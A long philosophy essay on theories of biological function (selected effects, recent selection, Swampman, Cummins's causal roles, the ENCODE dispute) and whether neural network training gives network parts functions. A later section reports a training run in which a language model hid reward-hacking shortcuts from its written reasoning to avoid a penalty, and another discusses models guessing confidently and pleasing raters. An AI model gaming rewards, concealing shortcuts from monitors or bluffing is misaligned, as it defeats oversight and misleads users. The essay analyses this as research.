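A penguin's flippers descend from wings that natural selection favoured for flight. If all past selection counted towards a trait's function, flippers would be for flying and every penguin's flippers would be malfunctioning. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith solved this problem in the early 1990s by counting only recent selection. On Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, a trait's functions are the effects that explain why natural selection has maintained it recently, so flippers are for swimming.

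The history of feathers shows how a function can change. Fossils suggest that feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and became useful for flight much later. On the modern history theory, the first feathers that helped an animal glide did so by luck, and their function was still insulation. Once selection began to favour feathers that were better for flying, flight became a function too.

Griffiths also suggested how recent the selection must be. The relevant period is long enough that the trait would have begun to degenerate if it had contributed nothing to fitness. Selection can continue throughout this period even if every member of the species has the trait, because it removes harmful mutations as they arise.

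If a trait's function depends on recent selection, the trait could lose its function while remaining as useful as ever. Peter Schwartz argued in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (1999) that this would happen if no harmful mutations had arisen for selection to remove, or if selection had been favouring the trait for a different effect. He proposed that a trait keeps its function for as long as it continues to be useful. This seems right, but it partly supports critics who think that usefulness was always what mattered.

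### What the frog's snap is for

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose that in the ponds where frogs evolved, all such things were flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection then favoured snapping at flies and snapping at small dark things equally, and that history therefore cannot determine which is the function. When the frog snaps at a pellet somebody has thrown, the mechanism has failed if its function is to catch flies, but worked if its function is to catch small dark things.

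The usual reply is that a trait is selected *for* an effect only if that effect helped cause the trait's success. Hearts have always thumped as they pumped, but only the pumping helped animals to survive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping. This distinction is less helpful for frogs. Their eyes detected flies by their size, darkness and movement, and catching flies helped because they were nutritious, so describing the target as a small, dark, moving thing or as food picks out something that contributed to the frogs' success either way.

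Neander noticed that this problem is common. In her example, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which increases the uptake of oxygen. This lets the antelope live on higher ground, where the richer summer pasture keeps it healthier. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread, so selection favoured the gene for all of them.

Griffiths and Goode call this indeterminacy genuine but harmless. On their view, a heart specialist can say that the heart is for pumping and a lung specialist that it is for bringing nutrients to cells, and both are right. Okasha made a similar point about the plankton. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, argue instead that a part's only function is its most immediate effect, the one it does not achieve by doing something else. The heart circulates blood *by* pumping, so its function is to pump. If more remote effects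 counted, the heart, the liver and the lungs would all have the function of keeping the animal alive, and functions would no longer distinguish what each part contributes.

Fagerberg and Garson draw a second argument from medicine. When blocked fallopian tubes make an animal infertile, its ovaries cannot bring about a pregnancy, but no biologist concludes that the ovaries are malfunctioning. Neander, who gave this example, allowed the ovaries several functions but used only the most immediate one to judge whether they were malfunctioning. Fagerberg and Garson find it simpler to deny that the less immediate effects are functions.

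Their rule is sensible for deciding which organ to treat, but it gives odd results elsewhere. Zebra stripes deter flies by reflecting light in bands, so under the rule that reflection should be the stripes' function, but Garson's own example of a function is deterring flies.

Neander also argues that natural selection can favour a sensitivity only if some ancestors had it, and no frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to how nutritious something is. The system must therefore be for responding to small, dark, moving things. The argument is convincing about the frog's vision, but the whole act of snapping could still be for getting food.

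### Whether ancestry matters to a living heart

Two hearts that beat in exactly the same way pump blood in the same way, even if their ancestry differs. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard concluded that selected functions are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects of their own. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, accepts that these functions lack the relevant causal power, but argues that they still help physiologists explain how bodies work. They might help because a textbook author describing a healthy heart needs some way to decide which of the many things that real hearts do belong in the description.

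Millikan answered the objection that William Harvey knew nothing of natural selection by saying that she was not analysing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Her definition is meant to be like the definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79, which is correct even though people recognised gold long before they knew about atoms. Neander thought it a mistake to give up on analysing concepts, but she analysed modern biologists' concept of function, so Harvey's ignorance of natural selection does not count against her analysis either.

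A harder case is a mutation that helps an animal the first time it occurs. Selected-effect theorists have to say that the new trait is useful but not yet *for* anything. Garson accepts this and holds that functions appear only after some selection has taken place.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, extend the complaint with four criticisms. Two concern what they call "bare" versions of the theory, which require only that earlier instances of a trait had the same effect and passed the trait on. Hearts reliably inherit their red colour as well as their ability to pump, so a bare theory cannot explain why only the pumping is a function. It also cannot explain what is wrong with wisdom teeth that emerge misaligned or get stuck in the jaw, as happens in about 25% of people.

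These criticisms are fair, but they apply only to some versions of the theory. Buller distinguishes strong and weak versions by the role they give to selection. On a strong version such as Neander's, the redness of hearts has no function because it never helped hearts to spread. The modern history theory can also deny that wisdom teeth still have a function, if selection has stopped maintaining them.

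The other two criticisms apply to every version. García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that natural selection does no physical work. It acts like a sieve, letting some traits through and not others, while organisms do all the work of surviving and reproducing. A theory that defines functions by selection therefore leaves out the activity that made selection possible. They add that such a theory leads to a regress, because the heart's function depends on the selected effects of earlier hearts, whose functions depend on those of still earlier ones, and so on.

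The regress can be stopped because Neander's and Millikan's definitions require only that earlier hearts pumped, not that pumping was their function. The first primitive heart could have pumped by accident, without a function, and still have started the history that gave later hearts theirs. A selected-effect theorist can also leave it to physiology to explain how hearts do their physical work, and use history only to decide which of their effects is the function.

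García-Valdecasas and Deacon are right that an effect has to benefit an organism, or at least its lineage, before selection can favour it. They prefer to define function by the ongoing work an organism does to keep itself from breaking down. This makes function a fact about the present, but they then need to explain how a heart that has stopped working can still have a function.

### Swampman

The best-known objection to selected-effect theories of function uses a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman walks, talks and has something in his chest that pumps blood. But that thing has no ancestors, so on a selected-effect theory it has no function. Boorse had already imagined a population of rabbits that came into existence the same way, and thought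 we could still say what their parts were for.

Millikan accepts the result. She says that nothing in such a copy could be defective, because none of its parts is supposed to do anything. The copy's heart is like fool's gold, which resembles gold enough to deceive people. In the real world, she argues, nothing so complex and so well suited to its own survival ever lacks the right kind of history, so we have learned to infer functions from appearances, and the inference fails only in imaginary cases like this one.

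The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with another example. A storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old car, identical except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level of fuel. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel or anything else, so it isn't broken, though we might say it is. This is persuasive about the car but less so about Swampman, who will die if his heart stops.

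### Purpose as the shortest description

The AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss Swampman in their *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*. Kumar thinks that evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart came to exist, but not what about a heart as it is now makes pumping its function. Since Swampman's heart has the same structure as an ordinary heart, he thinks it must have the same function.

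Petersen tests this idea by supposing that he spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood from around the world that happen to fit together into a sphere. He doubts that the pieces are *supposed* to fit, except in the sense that he intends them to. Wentworth answers that the purpose belongs to the pile and not to the separate pieces. Such a pile is far more likely to arise because someone tried to make the pieces fit than by chance. If a tide happened to wash the same pile ashore, the pile would have the same structure and therefore the same purpose. As the pieces spread apart, the evidence of optimization gradually disappears.

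Wentworth then makes the proposal more exact. Think of a computer program that produces a complete description of a thing. Sometimes the shortest such program has the form

argmax *objective*(*x*), subject to *constraints*(*x*),

which means "find the *x* that scores highest on this objective, among those that meet these constraints". If programs of this form are much shorter than any others, we can describe the thing well as the result of optimizing for that objective. The objective is then its purpose.

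Suppose a van leaves a depot and visits 50 towns. Specifying one of the 50! possible orders takes about 214 bits. But if the van took the shortest route, and we already have a map, we can specify the order with the instruction "find the order with the least total distance." If this instruction takes 100 bits, it saves 114, and we can say that the order is *for* saving distance. If the driver drew the order from a hat, the instruction would almost certainly save nothing. But if the draw happened to produce the shortest route, the order would still have that purpose, just as Swampman's heart would still have its purpose.

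Petersen likes the idea but has several doubts. One is that a rock also has a much shorter description than a list of its atoms, yet it isn't for anything. Wentworth answers that the saving in length must come from an argmax. Petersen then points out that the starting conditions of the universe and the laws of physics might give the shortest description of everything, and that physicists can even write many of these laws as an argmax, using the principle of least action. Wentworth replies that we should treat such knowledge as background and ask how much a *further* argmax shortens the description. People with different background knowledge may then disagree about a thing's purpose. Kumar welcomes this, because he had worried that the proposal was too objective to allow any ambiguity about what a hammer is for.

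The driftwood may be a poor example of Wentworth's proposal. When a stone shatters on a beach, its fragments also fit together almost perfectly, but we can describe them briefly, without an argmax, as one stone with cracks in certain places. A sphere with cuts through it might be an equally short description of the driftwood. Wentworth calls it a nontrivial claim that the argmax gives a much shorter description.

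Petersen's most serious doubt is whether the proposal can explain what a heart is *supposed* to do. Even if the best description of a swamp heart involves optimization for pumping, it doesn't obviously follow that a swamp heart that stops has failed. The van example shows that the proposal can meet this doubt only in part. If the driver swaps two towns by mistake, we can describe the new order as the shortest route plus a correction of about 10 bits. This description is still much shorter than 214 bits, so saving distance is still the purpose, and the swap counts as a departure from it. After about a dozen swaps, the description is no longer shorter than 214 bits, so saving distance is no longer the purpose. On a selected-effect theory, by contrast, even a completely ruined kidney is still for filtering.

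When Petersen asks for a system that fits the proposal, Wentworth suggests the weights of a neural network trained to play Go. We could describe the weights by giving the network's size and the loss it was trained on, instead of listing every weight. We would also have to describe the randomness left over from the starting weights, but the description would probably still be much shorter than the list.

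### Swampman or a message in gas

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski separates two meanings of "optimized". A thing is *historically* optimized if something, such as natural selection or a designer, optimized it in the past. It is *structurally* optimized if we can predict many of its features by assuming that it serves some purpose well. Swampman is optimized only in the structural sense. Demski is discussing the meaning of thoughts, but the distinction applies equally to the functions of organs such as the heart.

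Demski sees a problem with each view. Particles of gas constantly rearrange themselves, and somewhere in the universe they must occasionally spell out "1+1=2". If structure alone is enough for meaning, this accidental message means something. Demski thinks we must be able to consider the patch with the message on its own, and there assuming a purpose predicts the gas very well, even though it does badly for gas in general. By the same reasoning, Millikan's piece of driftwood might really be for rowing if it had exactly the right shape.

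If meaning requires a history, the message means nothing, but neither do Swampman's first thoughts. Demski is mostly willing to accept this, because Swampman's existence would take a miracle. He also suggests that Swampman's thoughts might soon gain meaning, because his brain corrects them to fit what he sees, which gives them a history of optimization. It is harder to see how his heart could acquire a function so quickly.

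Demski regards this as a choice rather than a dilemma. One can base meaning on structure to count Swampman's thoughts as meaningful, or on history to exclude the gas. The choice is unnecessary for Wentworth's Go network, which has the structure and was also trained.

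## Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

Wentworth's Go network has a training history, but selected-effect theories require a history of *selection*. If gradient descent is a kind of selection, the inner parts of a trained network can have functions in the same sense as hearts and kidneys, but if it merely adjusts numbers, they may have only the functions people intended.

Philosophers disagree about exactly what selection needs, but the usual ingredients are:

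- *Variants.* There are several things of one type, and they differ.
- *Differences in effect.* The variants do different things, or do the same thing more or less well.
- *Retention because of effect.* Some variants last or spread because of what they do, while others disappear.
- *Reproduction*, on some views. The successful variants leave copies.

Natural selection has all four. Gradient descent changes a weight without copying it, and it is doubtful whether it involves any variants.

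### Competing synapses

Reproduction is the easiest requirement to drop. In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, Garson (2012) discusses a brain area that responds to written words. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have favoured this area for reading, yet neuroscientists tend to think that recognising words is its function. Garson therefore defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its "differential reproduction or its differential retention" within a biological population.

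Synapses, the connections between neurons, do not reproduce, but some last at the expense of others. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for their first few months. About 80% of the cells in a normal cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. In these kittens, the vast majority responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because kittens raised in total darkness kept about as many two-eyed cells as normal kittens. The covered eye's synapses were displaced because the other eye's were active. The two sets of synapses may have competed for a substance they need, which the receiving neuron makes in limited amounts.

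Garson contrasts this with *neural construction*, in which a connection grows stronger because the neurons it joins are often active together, without weakening other connections. He holds that construction can amplify an existing function but cannot create one. If construction could create functions, any brain activity that strengthened its own causes would have one, even an epileptic seizure. His definition therefore requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Rocks on a beach don't qualify because, although hard rocks outlast soft ones, the rocks don't affect how long the others last.

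Garson's definition excludes neural networks by using the word "biological", but he used it only because he was writing a theory of biological function. The argument about the kittens doesn't depend on synapses being alive. A more serious worry is that gradient descent looks like construction, since it changes each weight in the direction currently needed.

However, weights do affect how training changes one another. Suppose a network's output is *a* + *b* and the correct answer is 3. If both weights are 0, training increases *b*. But if *a* is already 3 and *b* is 0, there is no error, so *b* stays at 0. The same can happen with circuits, which are groups of connected units that do a job together. Once one circuit does a job, there is little error left to drive the development of another that would do the same job. This is at least a mild form of competition, with the remaining error as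 the limited resource.

### Learning and regulation without a population

Nicholas Shea's account of function does not require a population. Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Shea lists natural selection and learning from feedback as separate ways for a feature to become stable because of its effects. Either way, the feature gets the function of producing those effects. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes.

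Butlin applies this to AlexNet, an influential 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity inside the network comes to accompany photographs of pandas. Training tends to preserve the combinations of weights that make this pattern lead to the answer "panda", and to change those that lead to other answers. The effects of the weights therefore help explain why the network still has them. Butlin grants that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, because natural selection changes how common traits are in a population, whereas learning changes a single system.

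A more liberal proposal counts the body's self-regulation as selection. When blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up more sugar and the liver release less. A specialised mechanism is promoting some processes and inhibiting others, and supporters of the proposal think that is enough for selection. They point out that examiners can select somebody for an award even if only one candidate sat the exam. Gradient descent would easily count as selection on this view, since the training code is a specialised mechanism that strengthens some weights and weakens others.

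The exam is a poor guide, though, because the examiners decided in advance what counts as passing. A pancreas has no examiner, so its standard has to come from whatever the mechanism in fact promotes. If a faulty pancreas kept blood sugar too high, that high level would then be its standard, much as 93% water became the goal of Nagel's diseased kidneys. Supporters can answer that natural selection sets a further standard, which the faulty pancreas fails to meet. But then the standard comes from natural selection, when regulation was supposed to supply it.

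### One step with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 1, the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent increases the weight by 0.4 to 1.4, which reduces the loss to 2.56.

Selection would start with variants, such as three copies of the network with weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Their losses are 4.84, 4 and 3.24, so selection would keep the third copy and discard the others. It would then need new variants, perhaps with weights of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, to reduce the loss further.

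Both procedures move the weight towards 3, but there are good reasons to deny that the gradient step is selection. Only one weight existed before the step, so there was nothing to choose between, and no network with a weight of 1.4 had ever been tried. The step also retained nothing, because it replaced the old value. Finally, a selected-effect theory explains a thing by what earlier things of its type did, whereas a slope describes what a slightly different weight would do.

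However, a slope is a kind of comparison. We could estimate it by testing weights of 0.99 and 1.01, whose losses are 4.0401 and 3.9601. Dividing the change in loss by 0.02 gives −4 again, and therefore the same step to 1.4. If testing two variants makes the step selection, then whether a part of a network has a function could depend on whether the computer found the slope by testing variants or by calculus. That seems strange, though anyone who accepts the selected-effect verdict on Swampman already accepts that functions can depend on history in this way.

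The case for selection is stronger over many steps. Once *w* is near 3, training keeps it there by correcting any change that raises the loss. The case is stronger still for circuits, because an early, weak version of a circuit lowers the loss a little, and the resulting gradients strengthen it. The finished circuit then exists partly because of what its earlier versions did, as a selected-effect theory requires.

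### Lande's equation and Whitelam's result

Biologists also describe evolution as movement up a slope. In 1979 Russell Lande published the equation

Δ*z̄* = *Gβ*,

where *z̄* is the average value of a trait in a population and Δ*z̄* is its change in one generation. *G* is the variance in the trait that offspring can inherit, and *β* is the slope of the logarithm of average fitness as *z̄* changes. The equation assumes, among other things, that the trait is roughly normally distributed and that an animal's fitness does not depend on how common its type is.

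Suppose that *z̄* is 1, that *G* is 0.1, and that the logarithm of average fitness is −(*z̄* − 3)² plus a constant. The slope is then 4, so *z̄* rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to 1.4, exactly as it would in a gradient ascent step with a learning rate of 0.1.

The resemblance is limited because 0.1 means something different in each case. In Lande's equation, it is the value of *G*, which measures variation. If every animal were identical, *G* would be 0 and the average would stay at 1, however steep the slope. In gradient descent, 0.1 is a step size that a developer chose, and the step doesn't require variation.

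In 2021 Stephen Whitelam and colleagues analysed networks trained by random mutation. This procedure makes a small random change to the weights, keeps it if the loss falls, and sometimes keeps it even if the loss rises. They proved that when the mutations are very small, such a network follows the path of gradient descent on average, while a single run follows the same path with random jitter.

We can see why with our one weight. Suppose each mutation is equally likely to raise or lower *w* by 0.01. The procedure accepts every improvement and rejects a harmful mutation with a probability equal to the rise in loss. At *w* = 1, a downward mutation raises the loss by about 0.04, so the procedure rejects about 4% of them. In 200 mutations we would expect 100 upward moves and 96 downward ones, a difference of four. At *w* = 2 the slope is half as steep, so the procedure rejects only about 2% of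 downward mutations and the difference is two. The average movement is proportional to the slope, just as in gradient descent.

This result is striking, but it only concerns the path a network follows. In selected-effect theories, it matters how the network comes to follow that path. One person can find a house by knocking on doors and another by reading a map, even if they walk down the same streets.

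### Evolution strategies

Some training methods are a form of selection. An *evolution strategy* makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores each copy, and uses the scores to produce the next generation. Versions that go back to the 1960s keep the best copies and make altered copies of those. This counts as selection because the variants differ in their effects, and those effects determine which ones are kept and reproduced.

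More recent versions average all the copies, counting those that scored well more heavily, and researchers have used such methods to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. If our three copies counted once, twice and three times, from lowest score to highest, the new weight would be (0.8 + 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 1.2) / 6, or about 1.07, a value none of the three had. Similarly, a child can be taller than one parent and shorter than the other, and nobody takes this as evidence against natural selection. So the gradient step can't be disqualified as selection just because no earlier network had a weight of 1.4. The better objection is that the step involved no competing networks.

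Developers add a more familiar kind of selection when they train several networks, test them, and release the best, much as a dog breeder chooses among puppies. This is true whatever method they used to train each network.

"Selection" is probably too strong a word for a single step of gradient descent. But Shea seems right that learning from feedback can give a part a function without being selection in the strict sense. The main reason for insisting on selection was to exclude cases like Boorse's broken hose, which persists because of its effect but was never compared with an alternative. Gradient descent does compare alternatives, even if they exist only in the calculation.

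### Selection among a model's attempts

Reinforcement learning is easier to classify as selection, because the attempts it scores are variants. They also affect one another's chances, since the probabilities of all possible responses to a query add up to 1, and making one response more likely must make others less likely.

Garson accepts such cases in animals, regardless of how the synapses change. In drug addiction, for example, drugs such as cocaine release dopamine in the brain, which reinforces drug-taking. Drug-taking wins out over other behaviours, and so it acquires the function of releasing dopamine. Garson says the habit would have this function even if every change in the synapses were construction and no synapse gained a new function.

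Similarly, a language model's habits can get functions from reinforcement learning even if the gradient steps that change its weights are not selection. Pretraining is different, because the text supplies the right token whether or not the network would have produced it. The claim that pretraining also gives rise to functions therefore depends on Shea's broader view, or on an argument like the one about circuits that grow from weaker versions.

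The addiction example also shows that such functions need not be good for anyone. According to some researchers, the dopamine system evolved to reinforce behaviours associated with rewards like food and sex. An addict's habit can acquire a function through learning and still reduce the fitness that the learning system evolved to promote.

### A circuit that survives fine-tuning

Most language models go through pretraining and then fine-tuning, so a circuit may have had a different useful effect in each stage. During pretraining, for example, a circuit that registers a writer's opinions could help predict what the writer will say next. During fine-tuning, people give higher scores to answers that agree with them, and the same circuit could help the model agree.

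On the modern history theory, only recent selection counts, so the circuit's function has changed, as the function of feathers did. Its first function was to predict the writer's words. Its function now is to help the model agree, provided that fine-tuning would have weakened the circuit if it had stopped doing so.

A circuit that fine-tuning never uses is a harder case. Griffiths counted selection as recent if it falls within the time a useless trait would take to degenerate. In a network, that time depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step in training methods such as AdamW. If fine-tuning lasts 10,000 steps and each step shrinks the weights by one part in a million, an idle circuit's weights would lose only about 1% of their size. By Griffiths's standard, the recent period would then extend back into pretraining, and the circuit would keep its old function.

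After training ends, the weights stop changing, so useless circuits no longer degenerate. A released model that ran unchanged for ten years would keep the same functions, which is not true of any animal lineage.

### Selected for and selected along with

Natural selection favoured hearts *for* pumping, while their thumping was only selected *along with* it. Lande's equation makes the same distinction when it is applied to several traits and *G* becomes a table that also records how far they are inherited together. Suppose longer legs raise fitness with a slope of 4 and longer arms make no difference. If the variance in leg length is 0.1 and its covariance with arm length is 0.05, the legs lengthen by 0.4 and the arms by 0.2. The extra arm length has no function, because it did nothing to bring about the change. Networks have side effects like this because the same weights contribute to many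 behaviours.

A recent case shows how hard it can be to know what training has selected for. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

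*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that yielded no production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solution features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

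If the penalty had reduced the shortcuts themselves, the model would also have mentioned them less, but the silent share would have had no obvious reason to rise. Suppose instead that the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their typical features did. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 were silent. At the end there would be 1,260, of which about 459 were silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801.

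Google also did something close to a control, a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training selected for leaving such talk out, because that avoided the penalty, and that the omission was not just a by-product of selection for success at the tasks. On a selected-effect theory that includes learning, avoiding the penalty is the function of the omission. If the omission also made the reasoning shorter, the shortness would be a side effect with no function, like the heart's thumping.

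The shortcuts presumably spread because they earned reward, but the comparison covers only talk, so it cannot show whether the penalty also encouraged the shortcuts. To separate such training pressures, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which of them make a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning.

### Whether a confident false answer is a malfunction

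Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary training and testing reward language models for guessing, which would explain why models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, a behavior users naturally take for a malfunction. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

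Suppose a model was trained under the lenient rule and developed a habit of guessing. The function of the habit is to score points by sometimes being right. A false guess scores nothing, but it doesn't make the habit defective, because a guessing habit that succeeds one time in five is working as it did when training favoured it. Birds' mating displays also fail most of the time, and biologists don't treat those failures as signs of a defect.

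An answer's confident tone may have its own function. If the people who scored the answers preferred confident ones, that function is to win their approval, which the tone can do just as well when the answer is false.

Some false answers would still be malfunctions. If a circuit had helped the network recall capital cities throughout training, and somebody then damaged the circuit's weights, the network might start giving wrong capitals. The circuit would be failing to do what training had favoured it for, just as a diseased kidney fails to do what natural selection favoured kidneys for.

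### What the designers intended

Users who complain about a false answer are usually applying a different standard. They bought a product that somebody built to answer questions correctly, and it didn't. Designers' intentions can give a thing a function whether or not it was trained, as with the camera. If a programmer writes a filter by hand to block certain words, the filter's function is to block those words.

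The function that developers intend for a network often matches the one that training gives it. AlexNet's developers wanted it to label pandas correctly, and training favoured the weights that did. The two can differ when a model guesses, since the developers may have wanted honest answers while their scoring favoured lucky ones. A confident false answer then fails by the developers' standard, even though nothing in the network is malfunctioning by the standard that training set. The two differ even more clearly in Google's run. The penalty reached the model's reasoning by accident, so nobody intended the silence to do anything, but training still gave it the function of avoiding the penalty.

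Millikan calls a function "derived" when a thing inherits it from the mechanism that produced it. Butlin points out that learning always has a function of its own, which comes from either natural selection or design. A circuit might therefore inherit its function from the training code that produced it, even if gradient descent is not selection.

Garson complains that we often can't tell which mechanism a brain structure inherits its function from. The area that responds to written words might owe its function to a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking patterns in general. With a neural network, we know the mechanism because people wrote the code, but it is unclear how to describe the code's function. The code raises a reward, and the developers run it to get a model that does its tasks properly. A circuit that hides shortcuts performs its function if circuits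 inherit the function of raising the reward, but fails to if they inherit the developers' wider purpose.

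## What the parts of a neural network are for

Selected-effect theories define a part's function by its history, but researchers who study a trained network often have only the finished weights. They usually switch a part off and see what the network can no longer do. This method best fits the philosopher Robert Cummins's account of function, which separates a part's function from the question of why the part exists.

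### Cummins's analysis

Most philosophers before Cummins assumed that a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that it explains how the system containing the part does what it does. Pumping doesn't tell us why animals have hearts, but it does tell us how oxygen gets to their muscles. Finding a function takes four steps:

1. Choose a capacity of the whole system, such as the body's capacity to deliver oxygen.
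2. Break it down into simpler capacities, which usually belong to the parts. Lungs can load blood with oxygen, and hearts can pump.
3. Describe the organisation that turns these simpler capacities into the complex one.
4. Whatever a part contributes to this explanation is its function.

One of his examples is an assembly line. Suppose the line makes cars. A worker may be able to fit doors, sing and speak Polish, but his function on the line is to fit doors, because that is the ability we mention when we explain how the line makes cars.

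The function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis of how *s* does *G*, if *x* can do *F* in *s* and the analysis adequately explains how *s* does *G* partly by citing this ability. The investigator can then analyse *x* in the same way, and stop when physics and chemistry can explain the remaining capacities directly.

The main strength of this account is that a thing's function doesn't depend on its history. Harvey could discover the heart's function without knowing about natural selection, and Swampman's heart is for pumping from its first beat. Cummins imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so its function is to cast a shadow, though nobody put it there to do so.

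Cummins also denied that natural selection explains why an organism has its parts. Single-celled organisms in fresh water take in too much water, and a structure called the contractile vacuole pumps it out. Some marine species also have the vacuole, although they tend to lose too much water, so Cummins inferred that pumping cannot be the reason for its presence in either group. He argued that mutation and inheritance give organisms their parts, and that selection only removes the less successful organisms.

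This argument is hasty. The marine vacuole could be a leftover from ancestors that needed it, like the wings that became a penguin's flippers. Selection also affects which mutations later generations inherit and build on, because it removes the less successful organisms, and without it hearts probably wouldn't exist.

### Pumping and noise

The weakness of the account is that the investigator chooses which capacity to explain. The circulatory system can deliver oxygen, but it can also make a throbbing noise at different speeds, and the heart's beat helps explain both. If the investigator chooses to explain the noise, the heart's function seems to be thumping.

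Cummins answered that some analyses are hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, and the more they differ in kind, because more of the explanation then lies in how the parts are organised. A heart's thump is much the same sort of thing as the body's throb, so calling the thump a function adds almost nothing. He admitted that this makes functions a matter of degree.

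Cummins's answer rules out the noise, but not every unwanted function. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini object that a neuron both transmits signals and gives off heat, and a causal-role account has to count both as functions. Cummins could reply that the heat contributes nothing to the brain's capacity to process information. But the heat does help keep the body warm, and his account gives no reason to ask about one of these capacities rather than the other.

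Malfunction is a problem too, as it was for Wright's definition, because a part has only the functions it can perform, and a ruined kidney can't filter blood. Dong and Piccinini describe a solution by the philosopher Brandon Conley, who holds that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. This works well for kidneys but is harder to apply to neural networks, since two networks with different random starting weights may have no corresponding parts. An investigator can detect later damage by comparing a network with an undamaged copy, but can't detect a fault that arose in training this way, because every copy will have it.

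### How much of the human genome has a function

A dispute about human DNA shows how far causal roles and selected effects can diverge. In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, the ENCODE Project Consortium (2012) reported assigning biochemical functions to 80.4% of the genome. The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it coded for a product such as a protein, or if it showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein attaching to it, in at least one of the 147 cell types studied.

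Many biologists had believed that most human DNA was "junk". Their critics took ENCODE's announcement as a refutation, but the biologist W. Ford Doolittle and others replied that ENCODE had used the wrong notion of function. If a sequence has a selected function, natural selection removes many of the mutations that damage it, and the sequence stays similar in related species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ENCODE Project and the ENCODE Controversy*, estimates at the time were that only 5 to 10% of the human genome had a selected function.

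*Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (2023), a later comparison of 240 mammals, found at least 332 million such bases (the "letters" of DNA), or about 10.7% of the genome. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, gives the same number of bases as 11.6% because he divides by a total of 2.85 billion, while the lower percentage implies a total of about 3.1 billion.

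| What counts as functional | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any biochemical event that ENCODE included | 80.4% |
| The same, leaving out RNA and broad marks on the proteins that package DNA | 44.2% |
| Only likely attachment sites for proteins that regulate genes | 8.5% |
| Sequences that selection has kept similar across mammals | at least 10.7–11.6% |

The 8.5% probably covers largely different DNA from what the critics mean, though it may look like agreement with them. Ponting reports that 88% of the 15.6 million attachment sites examined in the mammal study showed no sign of conservation.

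In *On causal roles and selected effects*, Doolittle and Brunet (2017) add an older argument based on other animals. Some lungfish and salamanders have up to 36 times as much DNA as humans, while a pufferfish has an eighth as much DNA as humans but about the same number of protein-coding genes. Unless lungfish are extraordinarily complicated, they do not seem to need most of their DNA, and there is no obvious reason to think humans are different.

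The philosopher Pierre-Luc Germain and colleagues defended ENCODE on the ground that it was a biomedical project. Medical researchers want to know whether a sequence affects something they care about, whatever its evolutionary history. Huntington's disease supports their argument, because certain repeated sequences help cause it. Selection never favoured these sequences for causing disease, but doctors need to know what they do.

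But even as a count of causal roles, 80.4% is too high. Cummins required a part to help explain some capacity of the system containing it, whereas ENCODE required only a biochemical event. Cells sometimes copy DNA into RNA by accident, for example, and ENCODE would count that DNA even if the RNA did nothing. Some ENCODE researchers did go further and mutated sites to see whether gene activity changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when leading members of the project answered their critics in 2014, they did not repeat the 80.4% figure.

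### Switching off parts of a network

Neural networks also contain much activity that may contribute nothing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that researchers can sometimes read a grammatical property from a model's internal activity even though the model's task doesn't require it. Finding the information there does not show that the model uses it, just as finding a protein attached to DNA does not show that the binding has a function.

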